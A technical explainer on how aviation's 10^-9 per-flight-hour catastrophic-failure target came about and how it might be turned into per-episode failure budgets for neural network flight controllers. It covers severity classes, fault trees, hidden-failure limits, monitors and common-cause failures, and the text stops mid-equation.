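# Translating per-flight-hour safety targets into per-episode failure rates for neural network controllers

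## What do a flight-hour target and a neural controller's failure rate each measure?

Civil aviation regulators limit the probability of dangerous system failures per hour of flight. For a failure that would normally destroy an airliner, the limit is about one in a billion, or 10^-9, per hour, which regulators derived from past accident rates. A neural network controller is software trained on data, rather than programmed with explicit rules, to turn sensor readings into aircraft commands many times a second. Engineers who test such a controller usually report results such as the share of simulated landings that ended badly or the share of camera images that the network got wrong, rather than an hourly probability. To translate the target, they must work out what failure rate per landing or per image would satisfy the hourly limit. This requires more than changing the unit of time, because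 the definition of failure also differs between an hourly limit and an image score.

### The hourly target

In the United States, the limit comes from section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for transport category airplanes, which include airliners. The standard guidance on meeting it is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular that engineers usually cite as AC 25.1309-1B. A manufacturer may propose another way of complying.

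The FAA's limits apply to failure conditions rather than to individual failures. A failure occurs when a component stops working or works incorrectly. A failure condition is the resulting effect on the aircraft and the people on or near it, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. For example, a dead hydraulic pump is a failure, while loss of pitch control on approach is a failure condition that many combinations of failures might cause.

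The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and gives each class an acceptable range of probability, in both words and numbers.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers at most | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some physical discomfort | Probable | Roughly 10^-5 to 10^-3 |
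| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload, possible injuries | Remote | Roughly 10^-7 to 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Roughly 10^-9 to 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

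The verbal terms describe how often a condition is expected to occur in a fleet. A probable condition is expected at least once in the life of every aircraft of the type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the combined life of all of them, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all. The lower end of each probability range only marks where the next term begins, so a design whose failure probability is below its range still complies. The FAA does not ask for a calculation when the condition is minor.

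The FAA treats these numbers as approximate guidelines. For the two rarest classes, it lets "on the order of" cover a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 could pass as extremely improbable. Meeting the numbers provides some of the evidence a design needs, but perhaps not enough. In one respect the rule is stricter than the number, since no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, and a manufacturer cannot normally avoid that requirement by arguing that the failure is very unlikely.

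The unit itself, average probability per flight hour, is a ratio for a whole fleet. Its numerator is the number of times the condition should occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, and its denominator is the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice engineers work from a typical flight:

average probability per flight hour = (probability of the condition in a flight of mean duration) / (mean duration in hours)

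If the mean flight lasts four hours, a condition with a probability of 4 × 10^-9 in such a flight has an average probability of 10^-9 per flight hour. This average is the same whether the risk is spread evenly over the four hours or falls entirely in the last minute before touchdown, so it is not the risk in any particular hour.

### The controller and its loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters, either by adjusting them until the outputs for known examples are close to the right answers or, in reinforcement learning, by rewarding good results in trial runs. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) writes the trained network as a mapping f from an input space to an output space. If training stops before the network enters service, f stays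 fixed, so the same input always produces the same output, even when that output is wrong.

A controller runs in a closed loop, which means that each output helps to determine the next input. Sensors measure the state of the aircraft, such as its pitch angle, its airspeed and its position relative to the runway. The network turns the measurement into a command, perhaps an elevator deflection. The control surface moves, the aircraft responds, and a fraction of a second later the sensors measure the new state. With x_t for the state at step t, y_t for the measurement of it, u_t for the command and w_t for wind and other disturbances, one turn of the loop is:

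u_t = f(y_t)

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, w_t)

Here F stands for the physics of the aircraft. Feedback can help a controller recover from its mistakes, because a stable aircraft barely moves after one bad command and the controller can correct the error at the next measurement. Feedback can also lead to further mistakes when a bad command moves the aircraft into a state that was rare in training, where the network is more likely to be wrong again.

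Functions that fit this description include stabilising control, which holds attitude, speed or path against disturbances; landing guidance, which brings the aircraft down to a runway; and collision avoidance, which picks a manoeuvre when other traffic comes too close. Perception also fits, although a perception network issues no commands. It finds a runway, a sign or another aircraft in a camera image and passes the result to a controller, which may be entirely conventional, so the network's mistakes enter the loop one step before the controller. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a developer of camera-based avionics, worked on visual landing guidance and then visual traffic detection in two joint projects on assurance for neural networks.

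None of these functions appears to have reached the controls of a certified civil aircraft by late 2026. The nearest case is Embraer's runway overrun alerting system, which uses fixed neural networks to warn the pilot and cannot intervene in the controls. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition covering those networks in December 2025. EASA certified an Embraer system of the same name on the E2 airliners in July 2026. Aviacionaldia's *Embraer E-Jet E2 Aircraft Receive EASA Certification for ROAAS Technology* (2026) reports that approval but does not mention neural networks, so it is likely, but not confirmed, that the two are the same system. For airworthiness, EASA (2026) still described AI as being explored to assist aircrew, with more advanced automation a longer-term prospect. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency's first AI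 rules were still a proposal that September. The agency's June concept paper had, however, expanded to include reinforcement learning.

### When a wrong output is not yet a failure

An example that Pai adapts from earlier work illustrates the units. A forward-facing camera films from a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. If the system confirms a sign, it can alert the crew or apply the brakes. Pai analyses only the alert, but the braking version is fully closed-loop because slowing the aircraft changes what the camera films next.

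The system collects the network's results for twelve images and confirms a sign once the number of detections reaches a threshold, whether or not the detections are consecutive. If the threshold were four, the network could miss the sign in eight of the twelve images and the crew would still get the alert.

The window is short because the pilot needs most of the detection distance to react and brake. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it stops. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. If the twelve images fill that time, the network processes about ten images a second.

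In this system, each decision takes one image and produces one result. A decision error is missing a sign in an image or reporting one that isn't there. An episode is the whole approach to one sign, ending when the aircraft stops or rolls past it. With the brakes connected, a closed-loop failure occurs when the aircraft enters the restricted area because the network's combined outputs over the approach did not stop it in time. The number of approaches in a flight hour depends on the taxi route, and an hour of cruise has none.

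The example also shows that severity depends on the failure condition, not on the network. Pai keeps the earlier study's classification of a lost alert as minor, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour, because the main protection is still a pilot looking out of the window. The limit would be far lower if the same network, with the same rate of missed images, were used in a design where nothing else would prevent a collision after a missed sign.

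Errors don't always correspond to failures, partly because some missed images do no harm and partly because harm can build up from outputs that all look acceptable. For example, a network might steer an aircraft towards a runway with a mean absolute heading error of half a degree. If the errors alternate left and right, they largely cancel. With the same mean absolute error, if they are all to the left and nothing corrects them, the aircraft ends up almost 9 metres to the left after a kilometre.

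### Three sets of units

A controller that updates 50 times a second makes 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 decisions in an hour of flight. Dividing that hour into one-minute episodes gives 60 episodes of 3,000 decisions each.

Machine learning metrics score a network on individual inputs. Object detectors are usually scored on precision (the share of their detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that they find). Networks that output a number are usually scored on an average such as the mean absolute error. A network that is wrong on one input in a thousand would do well on many image benchmarks, but at 50 updates a second it makes 180 errors an hour. Those errors might be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether they occur singly or in runs and on what the aircraft is doing at the time. Per-input scores don't capture either factor. Dividing the hourly limit by the 180,000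 updates in an hour doesn't capture them either, because it treats every wrong output as an accident.

In simulation, a tester runs the control loop from many starting states and counts the runs that end badly, so the results are per episode. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to bound what the controller can do, usually covers a similar episode, from a set of starting states over a fixed number of steps. Results per episode are closer to what the regulator cares about because they include the aircraft's response. But the tester chose the length of the episode, the starting states and the wind. A minute of cruise can repeat sixty times in an hour, whereas a landing normally happens once a flight and a traffic conflict may not happen at all. A rate of one failure in a million episodes can't be converted to an hourly rate until somebody establishes how often real flights contain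 such episodes, and under what conditions.

Conventional avionics software hardly raised this problem. Pai explains that engineers have divided numerical safety targets among hardware items only, while software was accepted on the rigour of its development process. Nobody had to state how often an autopilot program might be wrong per update. A neural network, however, has a measured error rate, and Pai expects regulators to require developers to connect that rate to the safety target. The guidance available when he wrote, in 2025, did not explain how to derive one from the other or which metrics to use.

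## Where does the figure of 10^-9 per flight hour come from?

The 10^-9 limit began as a rough estimate of how often airliners crashed in the 1960s, which British regulators then divided by ten and again by a hundred. The FAA sets out the steps in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
2. The aircraft's own systems caused about 10 percent of them, which gives 10^-7 per hour for all systems together.
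3. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour.

### Data, policy and convenience

Only the first two steps draw on accident records, and only loosely. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the group of European regulators that preceded EASA, repeated the derivation in AMJ 25.1309, their counterpart to the FAA's circular. They cited "historical evidence" for the accident rate but named no dataset. The FAA describes the 10 percent as a rough estimate.

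Accident rates were also changing quickly. Ashford, using International Civil Aviation Organization statistics, put airliner hull losses at 45 per million departures in the late 1950s and 1.4 in 1990. He counted departures rather than hours, and destroyed aircraft rather than severe accidents, so his figures can't be compared directly with the 10^-6. But the hull-loss rate fell more than thirtyfold in about three decades, so one severe accident per million hours can only have been roughly right for part of that period.

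The second step also involves a policy choice. The JAA thought it reasonable that systems in new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than systems in existing ones. The FAA describes a similar aim for its own first numbers, which was to add safety-critical systems to aircraft without making a catastrophic accident more likely. A regulator who wanted systems to become ten times safer could have arrived at 10^-10 from the same accident data.

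The third step is for convenience. To check a design against a total of 10^-7, a manufacturer would have to analyse every system numerically and add up the results, and could not tell whether the aircraft passed until the last analysis was finished. With a fixed share for each condition, engineers working on the landing gear know their limit without waiting for the autopilot team. The JAA called the assumption of about 100 conditions arbitrary.

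With this shortcut, nobody directly controls the total. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, every one would comply, but the total would be 3 × 10^-7. The total could also be well under 10^-7, because many conditions in a real design may be far below their limits.

### Concorde and the British requirements

The method started with the Concorde standard, which did not include the 10^-9 figure. That standard sorted hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The British gave numerical limits to the first three categories, but for catastrophic conditions they set only the combined limit of 10^-7 per hour. They set no limit for individual catastrophic conditions because no single failure, however unlikely, was supposed to be able to cause one.

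During Concorde's certification, the British found it "onerous and somewhat impractical", in the FAA's words, to prove compliance with the combined limit. When they copied the Concorde rules into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code for all aircraft, they added the assumption of 100 conditions and the limit of 10^-9 for each.

The FAA credits all of this to the "British Civil Aviation Authority", but the Civil Aviation Authority was only formed in 1972. *Instrument Approach Criteria* (1968) explains that in the 1960s an aircraft constructor had to satisfy the Air Registration Board to get a certificate of airworthiness. The Board was therefore almost certainly behind the Concorde standard, and the FAA seems to have used the name of the Board's successor. Either body could have taken the step to 10^-9, since the FAA doesn't date it.

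### An early target stated per landing

By 1960 the Board was considering how reliable an automatic landing system had to be. Researchers at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government group, had built equipment that could land an aircraft in fog and had to show that it was safe. Accounts of the programme give the required standard as no more than one accident in ten million landings. Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier*, cites a paper on equipment reliability that he and G. S. Bishop wrote for one of the Board's committees in March 1960. In 1961 the Board produced a working document on automatic landing.

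This is a target per episode. A landing has a clear start and end, so engineers could compare the target with a count of test landings without first working out how many landings occur per flight hour. The target also covers every way the landing system might cause an accident, so it resembles Concorde's combined limit of 10^-7 more than the later limit of 10^-9 for one failure condition, although Concorde's limit is per hour rather than per landing.

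Counting landings could never have shown that the system met the target. The researchers had made just over 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. By 1980 three British-built airliners, the Trident, the VC10 and Concorde, had made about 55,000 in service, roughly half a percent of ten million. The case for safety therefore had to come mostly from the design. For landings in the worst visibility, the Trident carried three control channels, so that the system could detect a fault in one and disconnect it.

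The Board approved a simpler, two-channel version in June 1965, and *Ear-to-ground* (1965) reports that 80 passengers landed at Heathrow with it a week later. It controlled the flare, when the aircraft's nose comes up just before touchdown to soften the landing. In 1968 the Board still kept its blind-landing requirements in technical notes and drafts because it was reluctant to "devise arbitrary rules and regulations" for something so new.

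### From Britain to the American circulars

US regulators expressed this safety target in words long before they gave it a number. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that introduced the current rule, traces the phrase "extremely remote" to a regulation of 1945. The phrase then meant what the FAA now calls "extremely improbable", and it still does in two sections of the airworthiness standards. In 1970 the FAA rewrote section 25.1309 to cover combinations of failures and to use probability terms. For the next twelve years, its circulars on the section gave no numerical values for those terms.

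The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the circular, introduced the numbers. It set out three probability classes and defined an extremely improbable event as one with a probability on the order of 10^-9 or less. The FAA described the probability ranges as goals and let them overlap, because probability estimates are inexact.

The 1982 circular also had an instruction for functions that an aircraft uses only at a specific time, such as landing. Engineers were to calculate the probability for that period and express it as the risk per landing instead of per hour. Read literally, this sets a limit of 10^-9 per landing. On a four-hour flight, that is four times stricter than the FAA's present method of averaging over the whole flight.

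In the 1988 revision, AC 25.1309-1A, the FAA changed the instruction so that the acceptable probability for such a function was to be "expressed in terms of" the operation's actual duration. That could mean a limit for the whole landing or an hourly rate that applies only during the landing. MathPages, a website on mathematics and engineering, complains that in both versions the FAA covered quantitative risk calculation in two ambiguous sentences with no rationale, and that industry and regulators interpreted them differently. Anyone comparing a modern per-landing figure with an older certification analysis needs to know how its engineers interpreted the instruction.

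The 1988 revision also made its middle class, "improbable", too broad. The class ran from 10^-5 down to 10^-9, so failure conditions with very different consequences could share a label. The JAA split this range by keeping the British "hazardous" class. The FAA only asked for lower probabilities for the more severe major conditions.

In the 2000s a working group of regulators and manufacturers drafted a replacement, known as the "Arsenal" version. EASA included the group's recommendations in its first specifications for large aeroplanes in October 2003. The FAA issued its own rule and circular in August 2024, which added the hazardous class and aligned the American categories with the European ones. The figure for a catastrophic condition was still 10^-9.

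The 2024 rule also added section 25.4 to the regulations, which defines "extremely improbable" in words. The number remains in the circular, which has no legal force, so the FAA could in principle revise 10^-9 without amending the regulation. Bombardier and Garmin had asked the FAA to put the verbal definitions in guidance as well, where they would be easier to change, but the agency refused.

### What "extremely improbable" means

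The legal definition of an extremely improbable condition covers only the fleet of one aircraft type. The FAA's broader aim is that the condition should never occur on any transport category aeroplane. But the agency certifies one type at a time, so each manufacturer has to show only that the condition is extremely improbable in its own fleet.

The FAA offers its numbers only for judging "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a term the appendix doesn't define. A hydraulic pump that wears out at a known rate seems to fit well, but a neural network with fixed parameters is a less obvious fit because it doesn't wear out.

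The values are a test for one failure condition at a time, used alongside engineering judgement. The FAA says they do not represent "accident-rate goals or expectations". Even a calculated probability below 10^-9 is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

The words "on the order of" are there because, as the FAA explained in 1988, component failure rates are not precise enough for accurate estimates of rare combinations of failures. The agency now allows a factor of three for catastrophic conditions, and may accept a larger one case by case when the probabilities are very small. Converting the target into a failure rate for a neural controller may give a result with several significant figures, but the target itself is good to a factor of three at best.

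### Does the number still suit modern fleets?

Fleets of popular aircraft types are much larger than they were when the British chose 10^-9. Each aircraft may also fly more hours for more years and carry more equipment that can fail catastrophically. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2024) calls the figure a legacy number that is not necessarily closely tied to current systems. If the objective is that no aircraft of a type should ever have a catastrophic failure, he thinks the number might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive.

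Some of Koopman's history is wrong, as he suspected it might be. He recalled an assumption of about 10 failure conditions and a Concorde design target of 10^-10 per hour, but the FAA's account has 100 conditions and no individual figure for Concorde. He also guessed that somebody had derived the 10^-9 figure from the size and lifetime of a fleet.

Ladkin (2024) corrected that last point. He said the number came from about three decades of experience after the Second World War, and quoted Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic Safety* (Civil Aviation Authority, 1982). Lloyd and Tye did make a fleet calculation, but they used it to show that the limit was sensible. They assumed a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, with 100 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour. A catastrophic condition would then occur somewhere in the fleet about once in 30 years, which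 they considered close to "virtually never".

Ladkin pointed out that fleets are very different now, citing 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and between 11,000 and 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, some since retired. The table repeats Lloyd and Tye's calculation for larger fleets, keeping their assumption of 3,000 hours a year per aircraft. Its last row uses 5,000 aircraft as a cautious figure for the 737 fleet.

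| Fleet | Flight hours per year | Average time between catastrophic failures, with 100 conditions at the limit | Expected occurrences of one such condition in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft | 300,000 | 33 years | 0.01 |
| 1,115 aircraft | 3.3 million | 3 years | 0.1 |
| 5,000 aircraft | 15 million | 8 months | 0.45 |

The third column supports Koopman. The two larger fleets are 11 and 50 times the size of the one that Lloyd and Tye imagined, both within his range of 10 to 100. A catastrophic systems failure every eight months in one type of aircraft is far from "virtually never". However, the calculation is a worst case because it assumes that every condition is exactly at its limit.

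The legal definition applies to one condition at a time, so the last column is the relevant test. Even in the fleet of 5,000, a condition at the limit would probably not occur in 30 years of flying, but the chance that it would is more than one in three, which is hard to describe as extremely improbable. The figure fits the FAA's broader aim less well. Another participant in the same discussion estimated that a rate of 10^-9 per hour across all airliners means one catastrophic accident every 6 to 10 years. Derek Jones, who had started that calculation with a lower estimate of flying hours, replied that he did not consider this extremely improbable.

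Howard had raised a related worry in 1992. The fatal accident rate of large jets had been nearly level for more than 15 years, so a growing world fleet would have more accidents unless the rate fell. He wanted new targets for air transport as a whole rather than a stricter limit for each aircraft system. These targets would include air traffic management, navigation and flight operations, which regulators assessed separately.

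Koopman himself gives a reason to doubt that a stricter limit would help much. Once the calculated probabilities are low enough, most of the remaining risk comes from failures the designers never anticipated. Reducing the allowance for known conditions from 10^-9 to 10^-11 would not make those failures less likely.

The FAA has kept the Concorde-era values, including 10^-9, because, in its view, aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe. Koopman broadly agrees that the industry has done well, at least when companies "don't game the safety system". This record is good evidence for the whole approach, which combines the numbers with backup systems, protection against single failures and engineering judgement, but it is much weaker evidence for 10^-9 in particular, because nobody has run a comparable fleet under a limit of 10^-8 or 10^-10. The record also comes from aircraft without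 neural controllers, so it doesn't automatically apply to aircraft that have them.

### Smaller aircraft and air taxis

The derivation can give figures other than 10^-9 for some kinds of aircraft, because the accident rate and the number of failure conditions can both differ. Ashford reports that American commuter aircraft had about seven times the fatal accident rate of larger airliners between 1980 and 1990. Starting from a rate seven times higher and keeping the other assumptions would give 7 × 10^-9. If the aircraft were also simpler, with only 10 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, the limit for each condition would rise to 7 × 10^-8. These figures illustrate the method and are not regulatory limits.

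New kinds of aircraft have no accident history on which to base a target. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA planned to apply the airliner figure of 10^-9 to electric vertical take-off and landing air taxis in its "Category Enhanced", which covers passenger flights over congested areas. Koopman, who has worked mostly on cars, understood the targets for autonomous air taxis with one or two seats to be controversial, with some proposals closer to the targets for cars than to those for large jets. A crash of such an aircraft would kill far fewer occupants than an airliner crash, but it would also endanger people on the ground.

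## How is the target divided among failure conditions, subsystems and a neural component?

The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour applies to a single failure condition, because British regulators divided the whole-aircraft target among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions. The manufacturer then divides each condition's target among subsystems and components, and all the combinations of faults that can cause the condition must together stay within that target. A neural network's share depends on what else must go wrong before its mistakes cause harm.

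### From functions to targets

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, before there is a detailed design. They list what the aircraft and its systems do, work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and classify each resulting failure condition by severity, which determines its hourly target.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from the second joint project between EASA and Daedalean, applies this approach to a neural network that finds other aircraft in camera images. It considers the network both as an aid to a pilot and as part of an autonomous aircraft.

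| What goes wrong | Severity with a pilot | Severity in an autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops working and reports it, no traffic on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| The same, with traffic on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| The system stops working silently, no traffic on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| The same, with traffic on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
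| The system gives misleading detections and nobody notices | Major, or hazardous with traffic on a collision course | Catastrophic |

The acceptable probability that the network silently stops working while another aircraft is on a collision course is about 10^-7 per hour with a pilot and 10^-9 without one. For the autonomous aircraft, a silent loss is hazardous even with no other aircraft nearby, because one could arrive and a collision could follow. The classifications for the piloted aircraft are too lenient if crews look out less carefully than they did before they had the system.

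Engineers allocate the target in the next step, the preliminary system safety assessment. They take a proposed design and work out how reliable each component must be for the design to meet its targets. When the design is final, they repeat the analysis on what they have built, in a system safety assessment. Each system typically has its own assessment, so the FAA also describes an aircraft-level assessment that considers them all together.

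### Adding and multiplying in a fault tree

The usual tool for allocation is a fault tree. Engineers put the failure condition at the top and work downwards through its possible causes until they reach basic events, such as a valve sticking, for which they have a failure rate. Where several events must all happen, they draw an AND gate. Where any one of them is enough, they draw an OR gate. For two events A and B, the probabilities combine as follows:

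AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is close to P(A) + P(B) when both are rare

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the failure condition, but would not if any one of them were absent. After listing all the minimal cut sets, engineers multiply the event probabilities within each set and add up the results.

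The FAA gives an example with seven cut sets and a 2.5-hour flight. Events labelled A are active failures, which happen during the flight, and those labelled L are hidden failures, which may have happened unnoticed on an earlier flight.

| Cut set | Active failures, probability per flight | Hidden failures, probability of being present | Product | Within the 2024 limits on hidden failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
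| 1 | A001: 2.5 × 10^-7 | L001: 4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | No |
| 2 | A002: 5 × 10^-5 | L003: 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-10 | No |
| 3 | A004: 2.5 × 10^-5 | L003: 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | No |
| 4 | A004: 2.5 × 10^-5 | L005: 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Yes |
| 5 | A002: 5 × 10^-5; A005: 2.5 × 10^-6 | None | 1.25 × 10^-10 | Limits do not apply |
| 6 | A003: 1.6 × 10^-6 | L004: 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Yes |
| 7 | A002: 5 × 10^-5 | L001: 4 × 10^-3; L002: 5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Limits do not apply |

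In cut set 1, A001 has a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 over the 2.5-hour flight. L001 has a failure rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present reaches 4 × 10^-3 by the end of that time. The product is 10^-9. The seven products add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, just under the target. Cut set 1 accounts for nearly half of the total.

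To allocate a target, engineers work backwards from 10^-9 per flight hour. They decide how much of that total each cut set may contribute, then derive the failure rate each supplier has to meet. The FAA sets the total for the failure condition and lets the manufacturer decide how to divide it.

In Pai's taxiing example, a neural network's failure to detect a sign is a basic event in such a tree, with its own probability budget. He assumes that the camera works, is properly calibrated and records the scene faithfully, which keeps camera faults out of the network's budget. He notes that the network's event represents insufficient performance, not a random hardware failure. Whether a fixed network can have a failure probability is disputed, but the tree requires one for this event.

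### Limits on hidden failures

The FAA's example meets the hourly target but fails the regulation because its first three cut sets break limits on catastrophic conditions caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. EASA adopted these limits in 2020, and the FAA introduced them in 2024.

A hidden failure can be fairly common and still produce a small product if the other failure is rare enough. The average across the fleet then looks fine, but some aircraft fly for long periods with only one more failure between them and a catastrophe. The FAA wrote the new limits after accidents and incidents to which hidden failures had contributed. A manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to make the design more fault-tolerant, for example by adding a monitor that reveals the hidden failure. It must then meet two numerical limits in addition to the usual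 10^-9:

- Once a hidden failure is present, all the active failures that could complete the catastrophe must together be "remote", or about 10^-5 per flight hour.
- The hidden failures that can combine with any one active failure must have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

A design can't combine a hidden failure probability of 1/1000 with an active failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, because their product would be 10^-8 per hour, which exceeds the 10^-9 target. The FAA gives two combinations that meet the target. If the hidden failure probability is 1/1000, the active failure rate can be at most about 10^-6 per hour. If the active failure rate is 10^-5 per hour, the hidden failure probability can be at most 10^-4.

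In the example, L001 has a probability of 4/1000, four times too high. Mechanics could reduce it to 1/1000 by checking for it every 250 hours instead of every 1,000. Cut sets 2 and 3 are harder to fix. They share the hidden failure L003, so the rates of their active failures are added together, and A002 at 2 × 10^-5 plus A004 at 10^-5 gives 3 × 10^-5 per hour. The FAA lets "on the order of" cover a factor of two for remote conditions. The example doesn't use this allowance, which might have covered A002 alone but not the combined rate.

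### Why a network cannot carry the target alone

If a cut set for a catastrophic condition contains only one event, the design is unacceptable, however improbable that event is. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight. It makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not really happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

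If a network's commands go straight to the elevators and a bad enough command near the ground would crash the aircraft, that command is a cut set with one event. The design would be unacceptable even with perfect evidence that such a command occurs only once in a billion hours.

This conclusion assumes that a network's wrong output counts as a failure in the same sense as a broken valve, which the FAA's circular does not say. The circular distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in a system's requirements or design and can cause failures. A network that misreads an unusual image is still doing what its parameters make it do, so its mistake looks more like a design error. The worked example below applies the hardware rules to a network anyway because that is the simplest way to get numbers.

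Adding identical copies of the network, like the Trident's three control channels, would not help. If three channels run the same fixed network on the same image, they all produce the same wrong command, and comparing them does not reveal the error. The design needs a second channel that works differently, or a monitor that can detect dangerous commands and hand control to a backup.

Cima and colleagues describe a layout for the monitored version, taken from ASTM standard F3269-17. A complex function, which could be a neural network, flies the aircraft. A simpler safety monitor watches it and can switch control to a recovery controller. When they wrote, EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

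*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small version built on a wheeled rover that could reach about 3 metres per second. A four-layer network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, drove the rover. The monitor defined three zones of increasing collision risk. In the first two, a simple safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 metre per second respectively. In the third, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it.

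### A controller and a monitor

Suppose a neural controller produces dangerous commands at a rate of 10^-5 per flight hour, and its monitor misses one in 10,000 of them. If the misses are independent of the dangerous commands, the rate of catastrophe is:

10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9 per flight hour

With the monitor in place, the controller's allowed failure rate is 10,000 times higher than the 10^-9 it would have needed alone. A controller alone would also have broken the single-failure rule. The monitor's allowance has to cover everything that could prevent a rescue. The monitor might miss the bad command, the switch might stick, or the backup might fail when it takes over. These failures sit under an OR gate, so their probabilities add up, and the total must not exceed one in 10,000.

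The pair also uses the whole target. If half of the target were allocated to combinations of sensor and actuator faults, the controller's failure rate could be at most 5 × 10^-6 per hour with the same monitor.

Improving the monitor would not always allow a less reliable controller. If the monitor missed only one dangerous command in a million, the multiplication would permit a controller that produced one every thousand hours. However, if a broken monitor could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the limit on the remaining active failures would still restrict the controller to about 10^-5 dangerous commands per hour. The manufacturer could avoid that limit by testing the monitor before every flight. This test finds broken monitors, but not working ones that will misjudge an unusual image. The FAA wrote its limits for broken monitors, so combining both kinds of miss into a single figure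 of one in 10,000 is another simplification.

The assumption of independence matters more than any of this. Suppose that 1 percent of the inputs that make the controller dangerous also defeat the monitor, perhaps because low sun on a wet runway confuses both. Let r be the rate of dangerous commands, s the share of them that defeat the monitor for the same reason, and m the chance that the monitor misses one of the others:

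rate of catastrophe = r × [s + (1 − s) × m]

With r = 10^-5, s = 0.01 and m = 10^-4, this gives 1.01 × 10^-7 per flight hour, about a hundred times the target.

| Share of dangerous inputs that also defeat the monitor | Rate of catastrophe per flight hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10^-9 |
| 0.01 percent | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 1 percent | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 10 percent | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

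If the shared inputs make up 1 percent of the dangerous ones, reducing the monitor's other misses barely helps. Lowering m from one in 10,000 to one in a million would only reduce the result from 1.01 × 10^-7 to 1.00 × 10^-7. To stay within the factor of three that the FAA tolerates, the manufacturer would have to show that the shared inputs make up no more than about 0.02 percent of the dangerous ones. Dangerous inputs are rare, so it would be very hard to collect enough of them to measure that percentage.

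The single-failure rule makes this worse, because the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. On a strict reading, a controller and monitor that fail on the same image have suffered a single failure, which would be unacceptable however low its calculated probability.

### Looking for common causes

Engineers already had this problem with hardware. Two hydraulic systems may each be very reliable, but if their pipes run side by side, one burst tyre can cut both. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check any independence that their fault trees assume. It divides the work into zonal analysis, which covers equipment installed close together; particular risk analysis, which covers all the systems that an outside event such as a bird strike or a fire could damage; and common mode analysis, which covers shared mistakes in specification,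 design, manufacture or maintenance.

All three analyses apply to a controller and its monitor. The two components might share a camera, a power supply or a processor, which engineers know how to find and separate. Common mode analysis is the difficult one, because the shared cause may lie in the training data. If neither network's training data included many snow-covered runways, both may be unreliable over snow, even if two companies built them independently.

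Software engineers met the same difficulty with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews this history. In one experiment, 24 of the programs failed, and they did so together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A small number of fault types caused most of the simultaneous failures.

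Eckhardt and Lee had explained why this should be expected. Some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that work independently tend to fail on the same ones. If θ(x) is the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x, then over all inputs:

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

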